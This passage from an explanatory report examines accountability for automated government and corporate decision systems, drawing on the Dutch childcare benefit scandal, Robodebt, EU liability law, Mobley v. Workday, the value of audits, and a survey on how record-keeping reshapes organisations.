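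The data protection authority had the power to punish, but it did not report until 2020. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* summarises its finding that tax officials had acted illegally and discriminated by keeping data on the nationalities of 1.4 million people. By then a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists from Trouw and RTL Nieuws had forced the matter into the open.

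A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the Dutch state had done parents an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of mostly low-income parents and caregivers, and that the scandal brought down the government. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million and €3.7 million, which in effect moved money from one part of the state to another.

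### What the parents have received

Compensation has been expensive and slow. In February 2026 the Dutch government told parliament that it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to questions from the lower house, reports that the state had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025 and paid them just over €1.7 billion under the main compensation schemes. It had spent about €6.9 billion on the whole recovery operation, which also includes paying off debts and supporting families. About a third of the recognised victims (14,805) had failed an initial check, so they had been through another wrong or premature rejection, this time from the body set up to put things right.

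The courts had ordered that body 17,937 times to decide a case by a particular date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79 per cent). Parents or officials who needed a file waited an average of 91 days in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026. When asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a figure.

Many parents also claim for further losses, such as damage to their health. They can use a government website or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which estimates the loss. Four out of five choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long. In September, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing around 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*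 (2026) reported that by October the government expected to miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027, and that each further year would cost about €200 million. The minister responsible is Sandra Palmen, who wrote the memo in 2017.

Who counts as a victim is still an open question. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. The state argued that it had wronged only the mother, who had applied for the benefit. The court agreed that the benefit rules protect applicants and not their children, but found that the state had also breached an unwritten duty of care, because it could foresee that eight years of reclaiming large sums would push the family into serious hardship and had given too little weight to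 the children's interests.

The court called the case exceptional and warned that other children can't automatically rely on the ruling. It has not yet decided what these children lost. Still, the ruling is a useful corrective for assurance schemes, which tend to define affected people as those the system makes decisions about. That definition would leave out these children, because the system never made a decision about them.

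### Robodebt: a wrong sum that anyone could check

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm without AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax office records. If the figures didn't match and the claimant supplied no other evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the claimant's income for every fortnight.

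Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But the system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (the figures are invented, but the real rules worked this way), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 each fortnight and demands 13 × A$425 = A$5,525.

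This calculation was simple, so methods for explaining complex models would not have helped. The letters often didn't make clear that the government had averaged the income, and people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove the debt. In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from the families of people who had taken their own lives.

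Some people in government had reason to suspect the illegality. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 left out this advice. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, reached a similar conclusion in draft advice to the same department, which never had it finalised.

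Individual appeals also exposed the problem, but they corrected only some decisions and protected the system that produced them. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the result for each person who had appealed, did not challenge his reasoning in a higher court, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people with identical debts could not learn of them.

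Outside review then made matters worse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not decide whether it was lawful. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators. Ministers and departments nevertheless cited the Ombudsman's report as independent reassurance. The government also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, but PwC never delivered a final report.

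A lawsuit ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid organisation, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis. A concession in open court was harder to limit to one case than a tribunal decision, because it also applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts.

The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. It agreed to cancel or refund the debts and, in a 2020 settlement, to pay another A$112 million, or less than A$300 per person. The claimants later had grounds to reopen the case because of the royal commission's evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

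The consequences were milder for officials. In 2024 an inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those still employed faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the inquiry could do little to those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission at first refused to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

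In both countries, lawyers inside the government had identified the fault years before the public did. An assurance scheme that only produced more internal reports might not have changed much, because nobody who read those reports had the power to stop the automated scheme.

### Suing a developer in the EU

Both scandals involved governments, which can pay compensation. People harmed by a private company's system have to find someone they can sue and prove their case. In the EU, the main new tool for doing so is the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

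The directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. It now explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It also deals with the problem that the developer has most of the evidence:

- If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
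- If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same applies if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

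Kun points out that people can be sanctioned for refusing to answer as well as for answering badly. The presumption of a defect is a sanction for refusing to answer. It is clever because it puts a developer that has lost its records in the same position as one that hides them.

The directive would not help the loan applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. A refused loan causes purely financial loss, and neither that nor discrimination is enough for a claim. Someone who developed clinical depression after a false debt notice might have a case against the developer, but she would have to persuade a court that the software fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect. The directive also does not apply to the bank unless it made or substantially modified the software.

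A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to her problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed in some circumstances that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. The proposal could have helped with discrimination claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Businesses had complained that the directive would overlap with other laws. They were partly right about injuries, but the withdrawal left a gap for people refused loans or jobs.

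The applicant is left with national law and the GDPR. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by unlawful use of their data, so she has at least an arguable claim against a credit agency that attaches someone else's debts to her file. She has to prove the breach, the damage and that one caused the other. But if several organisations were involved in the same use of her data and are responsible for the damage, each is liable to her for all of it, and they divide the bill among themselves. This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, since she doesn't have to work out each one's share of the blame. She may have to sue, though, and the compensation may not cover her legal fees.

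### Mobley v. Workday

American law has approached the same problem through discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used hiring software from Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

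Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California rejected part of this defence. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening and rejection of candidates to it, as Mobley alleged. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

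Whether a software publisher counts as an agent depends on what the software does. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates doesn't make its publisher an agent, because the employer still decides how to sort them. A tool that scores candidates and rejects some by itself does a recruiter's work. On the judge's reasoning, it would be strange if discrimination law applied to the recruiter but stopped applying once software took over that work.

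In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the case to go ahead as a collective action on age discrimination, open to people aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. Workday had said in a court filing that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. Workday denies that its products discriminate. These rulings decided only which claims could proceed, and Mobley would still have to prove that the software put older applicants at a disadvantage.

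The agency argument helps applicants because one case against a vendor can address a fault in software that hundreds of employers use. Someone with 100 rejections could not realistically sue each employer separately. The argument also makes up for a weakness in New York's audit law, which places no duties on vendors. But it works only where the law already forbids the harm. It does not help an applicant whose CV the software misread for reasons unrelated to her age, race, sex or disability.

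### What a certificate or audit is worth in court

An audit or certificate generally doesn't protect a bank from such claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts take safety requirements into account when they decide whether a product was defective, but a developer can't escape liability just by showing that it held a certificate. The EU's AI Act presumes that systems built to official European standards meet its requirements, but this presumption is about regulatory compliance and doesn't settle a private claim.

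In claims based on fault, an audit can help a bank show that it took reasonable care. But if the auditor warned about mismatched credit files and the bank did nothing, the report is strong evidence for the applicant. The legal advice on Robodebt served as such evidence once the claimants had it. Some companies will conclude that they should avoid written warnings, and legislators could counter this by rewarding those that find and fix their own faults. Texas has partly done this with a law in force since January 2026. A company can defend itself against the state's attorney general by showing that it found a violation through its own testing, or that it substantially followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

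An auditor usually owes its duties to its client, and the person harmed by the decision has no contract with it. The best-known precedent is a medical case in which a French company, PIP, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products, although they had to act if there were signs of a problem. The court left liability to national law. The German woman who had brought the case lost, while French courts found the certifier negligent and ordered it to compensate women there.

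AI certificates could easily lead to the same dispute. TÜV Rheinland had certified a management system, as auditors do under ISO/IEC 42001, and patients took this as a statement about the implants. An affected person should be able to sue an auditor who ignored clear warning signs, even without a contract. It would be unfair to make the auditor pay for everything it never agreed to examine, so schemes should state in the certificate what the auditor did not check.

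### What record-keeping does to an organisation

All of these routes depend on records, and most proposals for accountability call for more record-keeping. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines the side effects. It starts from the computer scientist Philip Agre's 1993 observation that organisations have to rearrange work before computers can track it. They divide the activity into units, define how the units fit together, get people to work that way, install the means of recording, and then analyse the results. Agre called this process *capture*. Chappidi and colleagues call it "accountability capture" when the purpose of recording is to make someone accountable.

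Suppose the bank wants to know why its clerks overrule the loan software. It requires them to choose one of six permitted reasons whenever they depart from the score, but asks for no reason when they agree with it. A clerk who thinks the applicant's missed payments look odd may find that none of the six reasons fits, and a busy clerk will notice that agreeing is quicker. Clerks then accept scores they would otherwise have questioned, which weakens human oversight even though the bank now has better records of it.

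To see whether such effects occur, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with experience in software development through an online platform. They selected 100 who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The participants came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Among their answers:

| Finding | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
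| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade it | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
| The organisation uses the records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| The organisation keeps records for legal or regulatory compliance | 31% |

In the comments, one participant reported seeing people make mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reverse the changes after the audit. An auditor who relied on that data would have certified results that were in place only during the audit. Other participants described colleagues who became depressed or less active under what one called an "Orwellian feeling".

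The survey is good evidence that record-keeping changes how people work, but weaker evidence that it undermines accountability. Of the 58 people who reported changes in their organisation, 50 considered them positive, and some employees became more careful. The 23 per cent who mentioned resistance did not say how common it was. Most of the record-keeping was for internal purposes, such as improving the system, so the results don't isolate the effect of having to answer to a regulator or a court. Chappidi and colleagues want the people who design record-keeping requirements to consider the other effects of the records, but they don't argue for keeping fewer.

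Chappidi and colleagues found that only 9 per cent of respondents reported recording information about people who were affected by the system's outcomes but were not users or employees. They discuss this mainly as a question of surveillance, and collecting less data about outsiders is less intrusive. But a bank that keeps detailed records on its clerks and poor ones on the applicants it refuses could discipline a clerk and still be unable to reopen an applicant's case.

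The two scandals show that recording less would weaken accountability. The royal commission could establish who had known what only because officials left emails, drafts and memos, and Palmen's memo gave the Dutch parents the same kind of evidence. The scandals also support the concern about evasion. Legal advice left in draft is easier to ignore than a signed opinion, and a heavily redacted file technically fulfils a request for records.

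The bank could reduce the side effects quite easily. It could keep the records of disputed decisions away from the managers who assess clerks' performance, and ask clerks for their reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed with the score. It could also use a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that changes made for an audit would be detected. Auditors should also compare the bank's files with evidence that the bank doesn't control, such as the letters its customers received.
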